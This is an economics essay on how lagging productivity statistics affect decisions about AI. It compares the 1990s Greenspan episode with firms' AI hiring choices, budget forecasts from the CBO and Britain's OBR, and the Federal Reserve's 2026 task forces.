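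The American Prospect objects that the usual account of Greenspan's insight makes no sense. If statisticians understated productivity because they missed output, the economy was also growing faster than anyone thought, and it was no further from its limits. The objection is right about the output gap, because an unmeasured rise in output raises actual and potential output equally. Greenspan's case for holding interest rates steady also depended on unemployment being able to fall lower than the staff believed without raising inflation. He thought new technology was making workers too worried about their jobs to demand large pay rises.

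### Good inference or luck

*FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces Greenspan's reasons for his view through the committee's transcripts. Orders for high-tech equipment had been rising since 1993, which suggested that plant managers expected it to pay off. Pay and profits were growing while prices were not, which is hard to explain unless each hour of work was producing more.

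Greenspan also asked his staff to check the official figures. Slifman and Corrado (1996), in *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs*, broke productivity down by type of business. The figures showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely. Their study was evidence that measured growth had long been too low, but they concluded that the data did not support Greenspan's claim that growth was speeding up.

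The 1999 change in method raised measured GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1994 but by only 0.2 for 1995 to 1998, so on its own it made the acceleration in growth look smaller. The acceleration shows up because of other revisions and several years of strong new data.

Greenspan had also been too early in March 1993, when he told the committee that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the change was real. In the 2004 data, productivity grew 0.5 percent in 1993 and 0.6 percent in 1995. By 1999 he no longer attributed low inflation to workers' fear of losing their jobs, and instead emphasised global competition and a backlog of new technology.

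The best evidence that Greenspan was lucky comes from the 1980s. Paul Volcker, the chairman before him, and several colleagues argued that statisticians could not measure services, and they cited optimistic reports from business. The staff kept their estimate of trend growth at about 1.25 percent and were about right, since productivity grew 1.4 percent a year over the decade. Economists argued that the statistics were missing a technology boom in the 1980s, the 1990s and the 2010s, but later evidence supported only the 1990s claim. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that believing the data must be wrong is a poor reason to set policy without independent evidence.

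The success of the 1990s policy is disputed. Klein argues that interest rates were probably too low during the boom, which made the investment surge less sustainable and helped cause the later housing bubble. Even if policymakers had known true productivity growth, that would not have settled where rates should be. By 1999 the staff were warning that firms and shareholders spend more when they expect productivity gains, before the gains raise output, so a real boom can push inflation up for a time. The committee raised rates in 1999 and 2000.

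### How long forecasters took to notice

Like Greenspan's critics on the staff, most professional forecasters were slow to recognize the productivity acceleration that began around 1995. Edge and colleagues found that the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend productivity growth at 1.2 percent in early 1995 and at only 1.3 percent in early 1999, then jumped to 2.0 percent in 2000. The Congressional Budget Office raised its estimate from 1.3 to 1.8 percent by 1999 and to 2.3 percent in 2000. When productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, the council took until 1979 to lower its estimate from 2.8 to 1.5 percent.

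The forecasters behaved as if they moved their estimates of trend growth about an eighth of the way towards the latest year's growth each year. At that speed, if trend growth rose by one point for good, they would recognise about half of the rise after six years and 70 percent after ten. It was sensible to adjust slowly because growth in a single year varies by about as much as the trend shifted in either episode.

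Even with accurate data, forecasters in the late 1990s would have missed most of the change in trend productivity growth. Edge and colleagues applied the same updating rule to the figures as revised by 2004. For early 1997, this gave an estimated trend of 1.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent using the figures available then. Better data would have raised the estimate considerably, but the estimate based on revised data still rose only from 1.7 percent in 1995 to 1.8 percent in 1999.

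Slow learning also changes how a productivity boom affects jobs. In the model that Edge and colleagues use, people who immediately recognise a permanent rise in productivity growth expect to be richer later, so they work and save less now. Interest rates rise, and employment and investment fall sharply. If people learn gradually, they treat the early gains as temporary and work and save more while they last. Employment and investment then boom, as they did in the late 1990s. This result depends on the assumption that people choose how much to work, so it has little bearing on workers who lose their jobs to software.

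### What differs with AI

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. Esposito and Zhang count years from the first usable product, which they date to 1977 for PCs and 2019 for language models. Seven years after the first usable PC, 25 percent of American workers used a computer at work. Now 45 percent use generative AI for their jobs, a share that computers took about 16 years to reach. If the delay before economic effects shrinks in proportion, AI could change productivity growth faster than forecasters revise their estimates, because how quickly they revise depends on how noisy the data are.

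Hours worked are also growing more slowly than in the 1990s. CSIS attributes most of the recent productivity pickup to that weakness, whereas faster output growth led the 1990s boom from its first year. In 1996 officials had to decide whether to let a hiring boom continue, with inflation as the main risk. When hours are weak, officials also have to decide whether joblessness reflects slack that lower interest rates could reduce.

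AI could therefore lead officials to set interest rates too high or too low. If it raises potential output by 1 percent and officials don't notice, they will underestimate slack, and Taylor's rule will give a rate half a point too high. If instead displaced workers take so long to find new jobs that the natural rate of unemployment rises by half a point, officials who miss the change will see slack that does not exist, as they did in the 1970s. They would overestimate slack by 1 to 1.25 points and set the rate 0.5 to 0.6 points too low. If both happened at once, the errors would roughly cancel, but nobody knows how large either would be.

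The official figures also differ from those of 1996, which showed almost no productivity growth, so Greenspan had to argue that a gain was missing from them. They now show growth of about 2 percent a year, and today's dispute, including within the Federal Reserve, is largely about what caused the gain and whether it will last. Revisions that added missing output settled much of the 1990s argument, but such revisions can't show whether a gain came from AI or from firms shedding spare workers.

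## How firms decide before the data settle

Companies have to decide whether to hire, lay off staff or reorganise before economists agree on whether a productivity gain came from AI. Their own accounts could influence those decisions, because saved wages raise profit immediately, while training and reorganisation lower it until they pay off. A manager who can't yet judge AI from the company's own results may also treat national statistics, or news of layoffs elsewhere, as evidence of the returns AI usually brings.

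### Two projects and a one-year test

Suppose an insurance company has 40 people processing claims and enough money for one AI project. It could automate routine claims and cut eight jobs that cost $75,000 each, which would save $600,000 a year. The AI system would cost $100,000 a year, and severance and setup would cost another $200,000 in the first year.

Alternatively, the company could keep all its staff and rebuild the process so that customers get their money in a day instead of three weeks. That costs $800,000 in the first year, mostly for training and reorganisation, but the faster service then attracts new customers. The table shows the change in yearly profit, in thousands of dollars.

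| Year | Cut eight jobs | Redesign the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +300 | −800 |
| 2 | +500 | +300 |
| 3 | +500 | +1,200 |
| 4 | +500 | +1,800 |
| 5 | +500 | +2,000 |
| Five-year total | +2,300 | +4,500 |
| Value today | +1,714 | +2,893 |

The last row discounts later profits by 10 percent a year, because money that arrives later is worth less. With $c_t$ for the change in profit in year $t$,

$$\text{value today}=\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{c_t}{1.1^{\,t}}$$

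A manager who judges projects by first-year profit will cut the jobs. A manager who looks three years ahead will too, because by then the cuts have earned $1.3 million and the redesign only $0.7 million. The redesign overtakes the cuts in year 4 and is worth almost $1.2 million more over five years. The company would have to discount future profits by about 39 percent a year for the two projects to be worth the same.

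Accounting rules add to the bias. If the company spent $800,000 on machines that last five years, it would record a cost of about $160,000 a year, but it has to record the full cost of training and reorganisation straight away.

Most AI spending by companies also counts as a running cost. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives around the end of 2025. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65 percent of AI spending at small firms and 54 percent at firms with 500 or more employees.

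So far the redesign is certain to work. Suppose instead that it might fail and earn nothing after the first year. With $p$ for the chance of success, it beats the cuts only if

$$2{,}893\,p-727\,(1-p)>1{,}714,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>0.67$$

(The 727 is the discounted first-year loss.) A manager who puts the chance at 70 percent chooses the redesign, and one who puts it at 60 percent cuts the jobs. A manager with no experience of such projects might base that guess partly on public figures, so weak national productivity growth and headlines about layoffs could lower it from 70 to 60 percent even though nothing about the company has changed.

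If many companies decided this way, they would create some of the timing gap that misled them. Job losses would appear early, and the larger gains would come late or never, because few firms would have started the projects that produce them.

Fortune's *66% of CEOs are freezing hiring while betting billions on AI* cites a survey of more than 350 public-company chief executives and investors, in which 53 percent of the investors expected AI to pay off within six months, while 84 percent of the chief executives called it a multiyear project. HCAMag's *7 in 10 employers ready to cut AI budgets* reports that nearly 70 percent of 2,850 senior executives in five countries were prepared to cut AI budgets if they missed their 2026 goals. G-P, which sells employment services, published that survey, and the executives were describing what they might do.

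Financial executives' stated reasons for investing in AI don't suggest that most firms see it mainly as a way to shrink the payroll. When Baslandze and colleagues asked them to rate their reasons from 0 to 4, improving production efficiency averaged 2.9 and reducing labour costs 2.0. Executives may, however, prefer not to admit to cutting jobs.

### What executives report and expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of this kind, which reached nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey used existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. The American and British panels don't pay their members and recruit them by telephone to confirm who they are. This helps keep out impostors, whom paid online surveys of executives can attract in large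 numbers.

About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not changed productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not changed employment. Yotzov and colleagues put both shares at over 80 percent in their February version. Averaged over all firms, the executives' answers imply that AI raised productivity by 0.29 percent over the three years and had almost no effect on employment.

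Executives in the four countries expected much larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4 percent, jobs falling 0.7 percent and output rising 0.8 percent. About half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer staff. British executives expected productivity to rise 1.9 percent and jobs to fall 1.4 percent, so nearly three-quarters of their gain would come from having fewer staff. American executives expected productivity to rise 2.3 percent and jobs to fall 1.2 percent. The expected fall across the four countries amounts to about 1.75 million jobs by 2028, not counting jobs at firms that don't exist yet.

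British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce thought about two-thirds of the cuts would come from hiring fewer people, which leaves few traces in layoff records. That estimate comes from a small group, because only firms expecting cuts got the question, and only in half of the January sample.

These answers partly contradict the hypothesis that displacement shows first. Executives reported a small productivity gain and no overall change in jobs, and they expected job cuts later. Baslandze and colleagues found the same order in the United States. Financial executives' estimates imply that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6 percent in 2025, with almost no effect on employment. For 2026, large firms expected AI to cut their workforce by 0.7 percent, while small ones expected a slight increase. But a 0.6 percent gain is far too small to stand out in official productivity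 figures, so the effects may appear in the statistics in a different order than firms notice them.

Weighted to match the economy, the answers to the American survey imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI, or roughly 42,000 a month. The margin of error on the annual figure is about 240,000 either way. Based on the payroll survey's published margins of error, a steady loss of that size would take more than six months to detect, and only if the rest of the economy stayed on trend.

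When asked directly, executives said that AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025, three times the gain implied by their own revenue and employment figures. Their revenue and employment forecasts for 2026 also implied a gain of 1.8 percent. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue rises about a year after work improves, so a manager who looks only at first-year profit would miss the gain. But optimism could also explain these numbers, because an executive who overrates AI today probably also overrates what it will earn next year.

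### How far to trust the forecasts

Yotzov and colleagues checked their panels by comparing respondents' forecasts of sales and employment growth with what happened a year later, and the forecasts were accurate. This is some evidence that the respondents are reliable, but it doesn't validate their estimates of AI's effect, because firms can't observe what their sales would have been without AI.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8 percent over three years, and by the following winter they expected 1.4 percent. Their forecast for productivity rose less, from 1.5 to 1.9 percent. They may have been responding to their own firms' experience, or to a year of news about AI and layoffs.

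American firms have overestimated AI's effect on jobs before. In the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, about 5 percent of firms using AI said it had changed their employment, and the share was expected to reach nearly 12 percent in the near future, according to Bonney, Breaux and colleagues in *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*. In the second supplement, two years later, the share was 4.3 percent.

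It is unclear whether that 95 percent covers all firms or only those that use AI, as in the first supplement. If it covers only users, the effect on jobs is rare even among them. If it covers all firms, the 4.3 percent could be nearly a quarter of users, because only about 18 percent of firms were using AI. The narrower reading seems more likely because the figure for the first supplement matches the share among users.

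About 117,000 businesses, roughly 10 percent of those contacted, answered the second supplement (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Firms interested in AI may have been more willing to reply. Firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or spent more on it, were more likely to report job cuts. The share reporting cuts may therefore grow if firms already using AI expand their use, even if the number of firms using it does not rise.

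Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison of firms' expectations with their later answers. Firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected AI use to rise by more than 25 percent within six months, but it rose by only 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

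### Cuts made before the gains arrive

Some companies seem to have reduced hiring because of what they expect AI to do. The Return on AI Institute, a research group, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Almost 60 percent of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of gains from AI, while only 2 percent had made large job cuts tied to AI they had put to use (Bacudo, 2026, *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven*).

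The institute announced the result under the headline *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The ratio of thirty is misleading if it comes from comparing the 60 percent with the 2 percent, because the first figure includes hiring freezes and the second counts only large cuts. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* gives a different figure, putting the share that had reduced or frozen hiring at 90 percent. The institute's partner, Scaled Agile, sells training, and the announcement links training for leaders to better results. The survey is reasonable evidence that some firms act early, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

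Surveys by consultancies give very different impressions of how common AI-related cuts are:

- **Gartner** surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue. Angelo (2026) reports that 80 percent of the companies had reduced their workforce, and that those reductions had no correlation with higher returns.
- **EY** polled 500 senior decision-makers in the United States. Among organisations that had gained productivity from AI, 17 percent said the gains had led them to reduce headcount, according to EY (2025), while 47 percent had reinvested in the AI they already had and 38 percent in training staff.

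The results probably differ largely because the questions did. A company can report both AI use and workforce cuts without one having caused the other, whereas EY asked about cuts that resulted from AI gains. Gartner's sample also contains only very large companies, and those are the ones that expect to shrink. The lack of a correlation between job cuts and returns doesn't show that cutting jobs is a mistake, because companies with falling sales cut more staff, and returns may take longer to appear than the survey allowed.

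EY's other headline figure, that 96 percent of organisations investing in AI had seen some productivity gain, is hard to reconcile with the 89 percent of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that they had seen none. EY counted only firms that invest in AI and included gains of any size. EY also sells advice on AI. The central-bank panels are better evidence about ordinary firms.

Hiring plans alone are even weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In the survey that Fortune (2026) cites, 66 percent of chief executives planned to freeze or cut hiring through the end of 2026, but a company might do that because of AI, weak demand or high interest rates. Companies in S&P Global's monthly business survey expected AI investment to reduce jobs only marginally over the next year, and small firms expected it to increase them.

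When a company cuts jobs in anticipation of AI, no machine is doing the work yet, so the cuts are not strictly displacement. Suppose it lays off ten of its 100 support staff in January, but its AI system isn't ready until the following January. If the remaining 90 handle 10 percent fewer customers in the meantime, output and hours both fall 10 percent, so output per hour doesn't change. The job losses would appear in payroll records a year before any productivity gain, and if the system failed and the company rehired, the gain would never come. Cuts like these could create a long gap between job losses and productivity gains in the official data, even without hidden investment or slow statistics.

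### Why stated reasons are unreliable

Employers cited AI when they laid off thousands of workers in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that some may have cited AI to look innovative, when the real cause was slow sales, earlier over-hiring or changes in government policy. Critics call this "AI-washing". The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) adds that some companies appear to have cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, in which case AI caused the layoffs even though no AI system took over the work.

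Employers also have reasons to understate AI's role in job cuts. If staff hear that an AI system will replace them, they may resist it. Some politicians have proposed taxing companies that adopt AI, which gives executives another reason to describe layoffs as ordinary restructuring. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Even an honest employer sees only part of the effect. In the Congressional Research Service's trade example, employers in a government survey attributed about 11,000 layoffs a year to moving work abroad, while later studies tied about 76,000 lost manufacturing jobs a year to Chinese imports.

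The second number is seven times the first, but the survey covered only mass layoffs, meaning those that led to at least 50 claims for unemployment insurance. It left out smaller layoffs and jobs that firms didn't refill, so the gap doesn't mean that employers hid six of every seven lost jobs, and it would make no sense to multiply the layoffs that employers attribute to AI by seven. Surveys about AI probably miss the same kinds of loss, though. A count of AI layoffs could be too high, because some employers blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and still be far below the total number of jobs lost to AI.

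### Whether public figures change decisions

No published study appears to isolate the effect of official job or productivity statistics on companies' AI investment. The closest evidence concerns GDP. The government's first estimate of each quarter's growth contains an error that shows up only after later revisions. Binz, Mayew and Nallareddy (2022), in *Firms' response to macroeconomic estimation errors*, used those revisions to separate the true part of the first estimate from the error. In simplified form, with $\hat G_t$ for the first estimate of growth, $G_t$ for the final one and $\Delta I_{t+1}$ for the change in firms' investment in the next quarter, they estimated

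$$\Delta I_{t+1}=a+b\,G_t+c\,(\hat G_t-G_t)$$

*Can Public Companies See What the Government Misses?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, finds that managers apparently could not tell when the first estimate of growth was wrong. After a favourable first estimate, firms raised investment, production and inventories for about four quarters, and their response was statistically the same whether or not the growth was real. Their earnings fell in the fifth to eighth quarters.

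The pattern suggests that large public companies treat early GDP figures as accurate, but it doesn't prove that managers read the figures and acted on them. Banks or customers might react to the news first, and companies would then respond to easier credit or new orders. A study of GDP also can't show how firms respond to job counts, which come out sooner and less often contain large errors, or to productivity figures, which few managers may follow.

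Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though those on AI have shown participants research findings instead of official statistics. In November 2025, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues randomly assigned about 2,000 American and British managers to watch one of three videos, each around two minutes long (*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2025). One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

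Managers who saw the displacement video became less willing to adopt or promote AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of them scored below the control group's average. If the video had no effect, about half would have. They also planned for slightly fewer staff. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because more than 70 percent of the managers already felt positive about AI.

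If the managers acted on those intentions, early news of job losses would slow both AI adoption and hiring. This mistake differs from the one in the insurance example, where bad news pushed the company towards automation. However, the managers came from a paid online panel and stated their intentions within minutes of watching, and nobody checked what they did afterwards.

In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave some German firms information on documented productivity gains from AI and on how many firms in their industry used it. Their beliefs about AI's potential rose, and a year later they were more likely to have adopted it if the person who answered the survey had real authority over decisions. This is the best evidence that late news about productivity could delay adoption. But when Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, in *Beliefs about Bots*, told German tax advisers how much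 of their work software could automate, the advisers raised their productivity expectations but did not change their short-run hiring plans.

In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion gave randomly chosen New Zealand firms different information about future economic growth and measured their decisions six months later. Economists could use the same method to directly test how firms respond to the latest payroll and productivity releases, giving some firms only the job figures and others the job and productivity figures.

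### Investment ahead of the evidence

Delays in productivity data have not stopped investment in AI. US private AI investment rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to figures that Esposito and Zhang cite, while nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity. Investors were evidently willing to pay for gains that did not yet appear in official statistics or most companies' accounts.

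Most of the money went into supplying AI, though. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, puts the largest cloud companies' spending on data centres, chips and grid capacity at more than $300 billion in 2025, and businesses' spending on generative AI at $30 to $40 billion. Messer founded an AI company, and these totals overlap with the investment figures, so they cannot be added together. According to Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and median spending per employee at large firms was $258, roughly a day's pay. If the timing gap discourages investment, the effect is more likely to show up in this kind of spending, on retraining and redesign at ordinary firms, than in data centre construction.

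In autumn 2026 investors became less patient. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about returns on AI spending, how companies would finance it, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

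Doubts about AI companies' revenue and debts are a simpler explanation for the fall than official productivity statistics. The statistics are an unlikely cause because output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter. If those doubts make borrowing more expensive for other companies too, more of them will need projects that pay for themselves within a year. An insurance company that can't borrow $800,000 would have to cut the eight jobs even if its managers were sure the redesign would work.

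## How governments have acted on early figures

Governments rarely wait for settled statistics. They act on whichever signal has appeared, and the harm this does depends on whether AI is displacing workers and whether it is raising total factor productivity. The table gives the mistake officials risk in each of the four cases if they see only one signal.

| AI displaces workers | AI raises productivity | Officials see only job losses | Officials see only higher output per hour |
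|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They tax or slow a technology that is making the country richer | They spend the new revenue and leave displaced workers without help |
| Yes | No | They promise compensation that growth will never pay for | They take shorter payrolls for better technology |
| No | Yes | They blame AI for a downturn, or for new work that nobody has counted yet | They make little error if the gain lasts |
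| No | No | They restrict AI because of a slump it did not cause | They budget for growth that ends when firms run out of spare staff to shed |

Companies displace workers without gaining productivity when they cut staff for AI systems that then perform worse than expected, or when they replace people with software that is barely cheaper.

### A tenth of a point in the American budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes the budget forecasts that the US Congress uses. In January 2026, it listed generative AI among the things that would support growth in 2027 and 2028 (CBO 2026). The next month it put an AI productivity adjustment into its ten-year forecast, which CSIS describes as a first. The adjustment is small, adding 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Bove (2026) reports that by 2036 the economy would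 be 1 percent larger than without AI.

An error of that size builds up slowly. If productivity grows 0.1 points a year less than forecast, output is 0.1 percent too low after one year and 1 percent too low after ten. With $Y_t$ for GDP in year $t$ and $\tau$ for the share of GDP that the government collects in revenue, the lost revenue is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} 0.001\,t\,\tau\,Y_t$$

CBO projects that revenue will be 17.5 percent of a GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026. If GDP in dollars grows 4 percent a year, the loss comes to about $400 billion over ten years. CBO's own rule of thumb, which CSIS cites, gives about $300 billion. One likely reason for the difference is that some federal spending, such as new pensions, also grows more slowly when wages do. About three-quarters of the $400 billion falls in the last five years, so a forecaster who was wrong about AI would see little sign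 of it in the early budgets.

Three hundred billion dollars is about 1.2 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects for 2027 to 2036 (*How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, 2026). Other changes have affected the budget more. CBO estimates that the government's actions on immigration will add $0.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. In August, CBO confirmed a $200 billion increase in the deficit for 2026 alone, according to Lichtenberg's *Trump's $200 billion tariff hit swells budget deficit to $2.1 trillion* (2026).

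CSIS warns of a much larger sum, because its economist Philip Luck attributes the pickup in productivity since 2022 to firms shedding spare staff. He estimates that the government will borrow $1.1 trillion more than forecast over ten years if half of that effect reverses as hiring returns to normal, and $2.2 trillion more if all of it does. By the rule of thumb, $2.2 trillion corresponds to productivity growing about 0.73 points a year more slowly than forecast, which is seven times the AI adjustment. Luck's warning therefore applies to the whole productivity forecast, most of which has nothing to do with AI, and dropping CBO's AI assumption would remove little of the risk.

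It is also unclear how much of the pickup in productivity growth CBO expects to last. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that GDP will grow 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Bove reports that CBO expects the population to grow 0.3 percent a year, so output per person would grow about 1.5 percent. That is well below the 2.4 percent growth in labour productivity that Luck measures since 2022, but the CBO figure covers the whole economy, including government, where measured productivity usually grows more slowly.

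Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports economists' estimate that productivity gains from AI could save that much, but adds that longer lives, a shrinking labour force and a possible AI arms race would offset some of the savings. For example, a person who lives three years longer because of an AI-designed drug draws a pension for three more years.

CBO did not base the adjustment on a recorded gain. It finalised its economic forecast on December 3, 2025, five weeks before the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 4.9 percent productivity growth for the third quarter. It published the forecast on February 11, 2026, the same day that the bureau removed 898,000 jobs from its count for March 2025. CBO (2025) had already corrected its payroll figures for this overcount in September, using the bureau's preliminary estimate of 911,000 jobs.

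### Faster growth in the White House forecast

The Trump administration has counted on much faster economic growth than CBO projects. AEI puts the administration's expectation at 3.0 percent a year, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent. Because the labour force is barely growing, faster productivity growth would have to supply most of the difference. That would take a boost about twelve times the size of CBO's adjustment for AI.

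The choice of forecast changes how affordable the same policies look. Under the president's budget for 2027, federal debt reaches 121 percent of GDP in 2036 on CBO's assumptions and 94 percent on the administration's, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Growing 1.2 points a year faster for ten years would make the economy about 12 percent larger, which alone would lower the ratio from 121 to about 108 percent. The other half of the difference must come from higher revenue, lower interest costs and other differences between the forecasts.

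Early results have not supported the more optimistic forecasts. Lawder and Cowan reported that in early 2026 officials were projecting growth of 3 to 4 percent for the year and suggesting that the first quarter could top 6 percent, citing investment in factories and AI data centres. The government later estimated first-quarter growth at 1.6 percent. In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, forecast 5 percent growth in 2027. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) showed that by late August GDP was following the average private forecast from April. Growth was stronger in the third quarter, at 4.3 percent, but one quarter provides little evidence about a ten-year forecast.

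Steadying the debt would take growth of 5 to 6 percent a year, according to Ma (2026), well above the 3 percent that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has in mind. CBO's director said it is "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone can do it. He said that leaves changes in revenue and spending, which he called "inherently political choices".

### Britain's cut

In November 2025, Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year in response to a long run of weak figures. It estimated that the cut would reduce tax revenue by about £16 billion in 2029–30. Within months, estimates using payroll tax records showed output per worker growing about 1.6 percent a year since late 2024, compared with about 0.2 percent using the household survey behind the recent figures.

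The tax records help the British Treasury less than they seem to, even though they make the cut look like a mistake caused by bad data. They changed the estimated number of workers but not estimated output. Suppose a forecaster thought that 100 workers each produced £50 an hour, then learns that there are 97 workers who each produce about £51.50. Total output is still about £5,000 an hour, and the tax base is unchanged. If the forecaster raises the productivity trend without changing the forecast growth of the workforce, the new forecast will overstate output.

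The tax records support a modest upgrade to the trend. American forecasters have historically moved their trend estimates about an eighth of the way towards the latest growth rate each year. A British forecaster who did the same, starting from 1.0 percent and seeing 1.6 percent for seven quarters, would raise the trend by a little over 0.1 percentage points. That would undo less than half of the November cut. The case for an upgrade is even weaker for output per hour, the measure the watchdog forecasts, which grew only 0.7 percent on tax records in the year to mid-2026. Under the new official method it grew 1.7 percent, which would strengthen the case.

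### Interest rates and the Federal Reserve's task forces

Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, announced five task forces on June 17, 2026, to review how the central bank makes policy. One of them, on productivity and jobs, is to assess the economic effects of AI and other general-purpose technologies. On July 9 the Fed named three people to lead it, all with financial ties to the AI industry. A letter signed by six senators (Senator Warnock's office, 2026) lists them as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, an economics professor on leave at the AI company Anthropic.

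Warsh had defended the choice at a press conference in July, saying he wanted the best experts in the world and that each group could have its own "family fight". The senators answered that people who share a financial interest cannot provide that disagreement, and asked him to add members who represent workers. The objection has some force because the national figures fit a technology boom about as well as they fit firms shedding spare staff, which makes the judgement of the people reading them matter more. But the Fed's own economists support the task forces, and Carollo and colleagues there had already concluded that the productivity pickup mostly predates generative AI.

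The senators wrote on August 12, before the productivity group had begun to issue recommendations. In July, the Fed's web page for the other relevant group, *Data Sources* (2026), listed the group's leaders and mandate but no findings. The leaders are the Harvard economist Raj Chetty, the former Walmart chief executive Doug McMillon and the Chicago economist Kevin Murphy. Their job is to improve the "quality and timeliness" of the economic signals that the Fed uses.

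The policy question is whether expected AI gains justify lower interest rates. Warsh and the administration have argued that they do. In their view, AI raises the amount the economy can produce without inflation, so the Fed can let it grow faster. Their model is Greenspan's success in the 1990s.

In the long run, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that short- and long-term interest rates will stay above their averages of the past decade, partly because of higher federal debt and partly because productivity will rise faster. When companies expect new equipment to earn more, they borrow more to buy it, which pushes interest rates up.

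The arguments for higher and lower interest rates apply at different times. As the Fed's staff warned in 1999, firms and shareholders start spending before an expected boom raises output. Until output rises, AI adds to demand but does little for supply, which is a reason for higher rates. The argument for lower rates applies once the extra output exists. Some of Warsh's colleagues have resisted cutting rates before the expected gains arrive, and this delay is the best reason for their caution.

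Job losses also complicate the decision. Governor Lisa Cook has warned that displacement may come before the new jobs do. Unemployment would then rise, and lower interest rates would do little to reduce it. Officials who mistook the rise for an ordinary slump would repeat the mistake of the 1970s by setting rates too low. If a real slump instead coincided with a wave of news about AI, they might leave rates too high because they believed that cutting them wouldn't help.

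Estimates of spare capacity are too inaccurate to settle such a question quickly. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* reports that over three decades the Fed's first estimates of the output gap missed by 1.2 percentage points on average and had the wrong sign in nearly one in five quarters. CBO expects AI's total effect on output by 2036 to be 1 percent, which is smaller than that average error.

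Better forecasts of AI progress would resolve little of economists' disagreement about growth. In a survey that Brookings cites, economists forecast growth under three scenarios of AI progress. Disagreement about each scenario's economic effects explained about 50 times more of the variation in their forecasts than disagreement about which scenario would happen. Two economists can therefore agree that AI will soon do most office work and still forecast very different growth. Brookings recommends that the Fed publish the record of its past errors, adjust rates cautiously and remain able to act decisively later.

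Warsh's other idea is to get faster data from private sources. Axios' *A different way to view the Fed*, a sympathetic commentary, contrasts sales reports from big retailers with "dated" government surveys. Brookings is more sceptical, at least about prices. It estimates that sampling error accounts for only a few percent of the variation around the inflation trend, so checking prices more often would barely improve the estimate. The United States lacks a record of prices and quantities for the same sale. The Census Bureau collects revenue, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices, and the government divides revenue by prices to work out how much people bought. Such a record would also help measure productivity, because most of the error in early productivity figures comes from output.

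### Taxing, slowing and compensating

The most ambitious proposals about displacement have been based on predictions. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's Democratic staff on the Senate committee that covers labour used ChatGPT to estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and in December he called for a pause on building new data centres.

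A loss of 100 million jobs spread evenly over ten years would be about 830,000 a month, eleven times the noise in the monthly payroll figures. Payrolls instead grew by 496,000 in the year to September 2026, so the official count does not yet support the prediction. The prediction could still be right, because payrolls measure only the net change in jobs and the losses could come late in the decade.

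A tax on displacement could still do some good by making a few firms more patient and raising money for the people who lost their jobs. If the insurance company choosing between cutting eight jobs and trying a better claims process had to pay a yearly tax of 10 percent of the wages it saved, or $60,000, the present value of the cuts would fall from $1.71 million to $1.49 million. The redesign would then be the better choice if its chance of success were above 61 percent, down from 67 percent without the tax.

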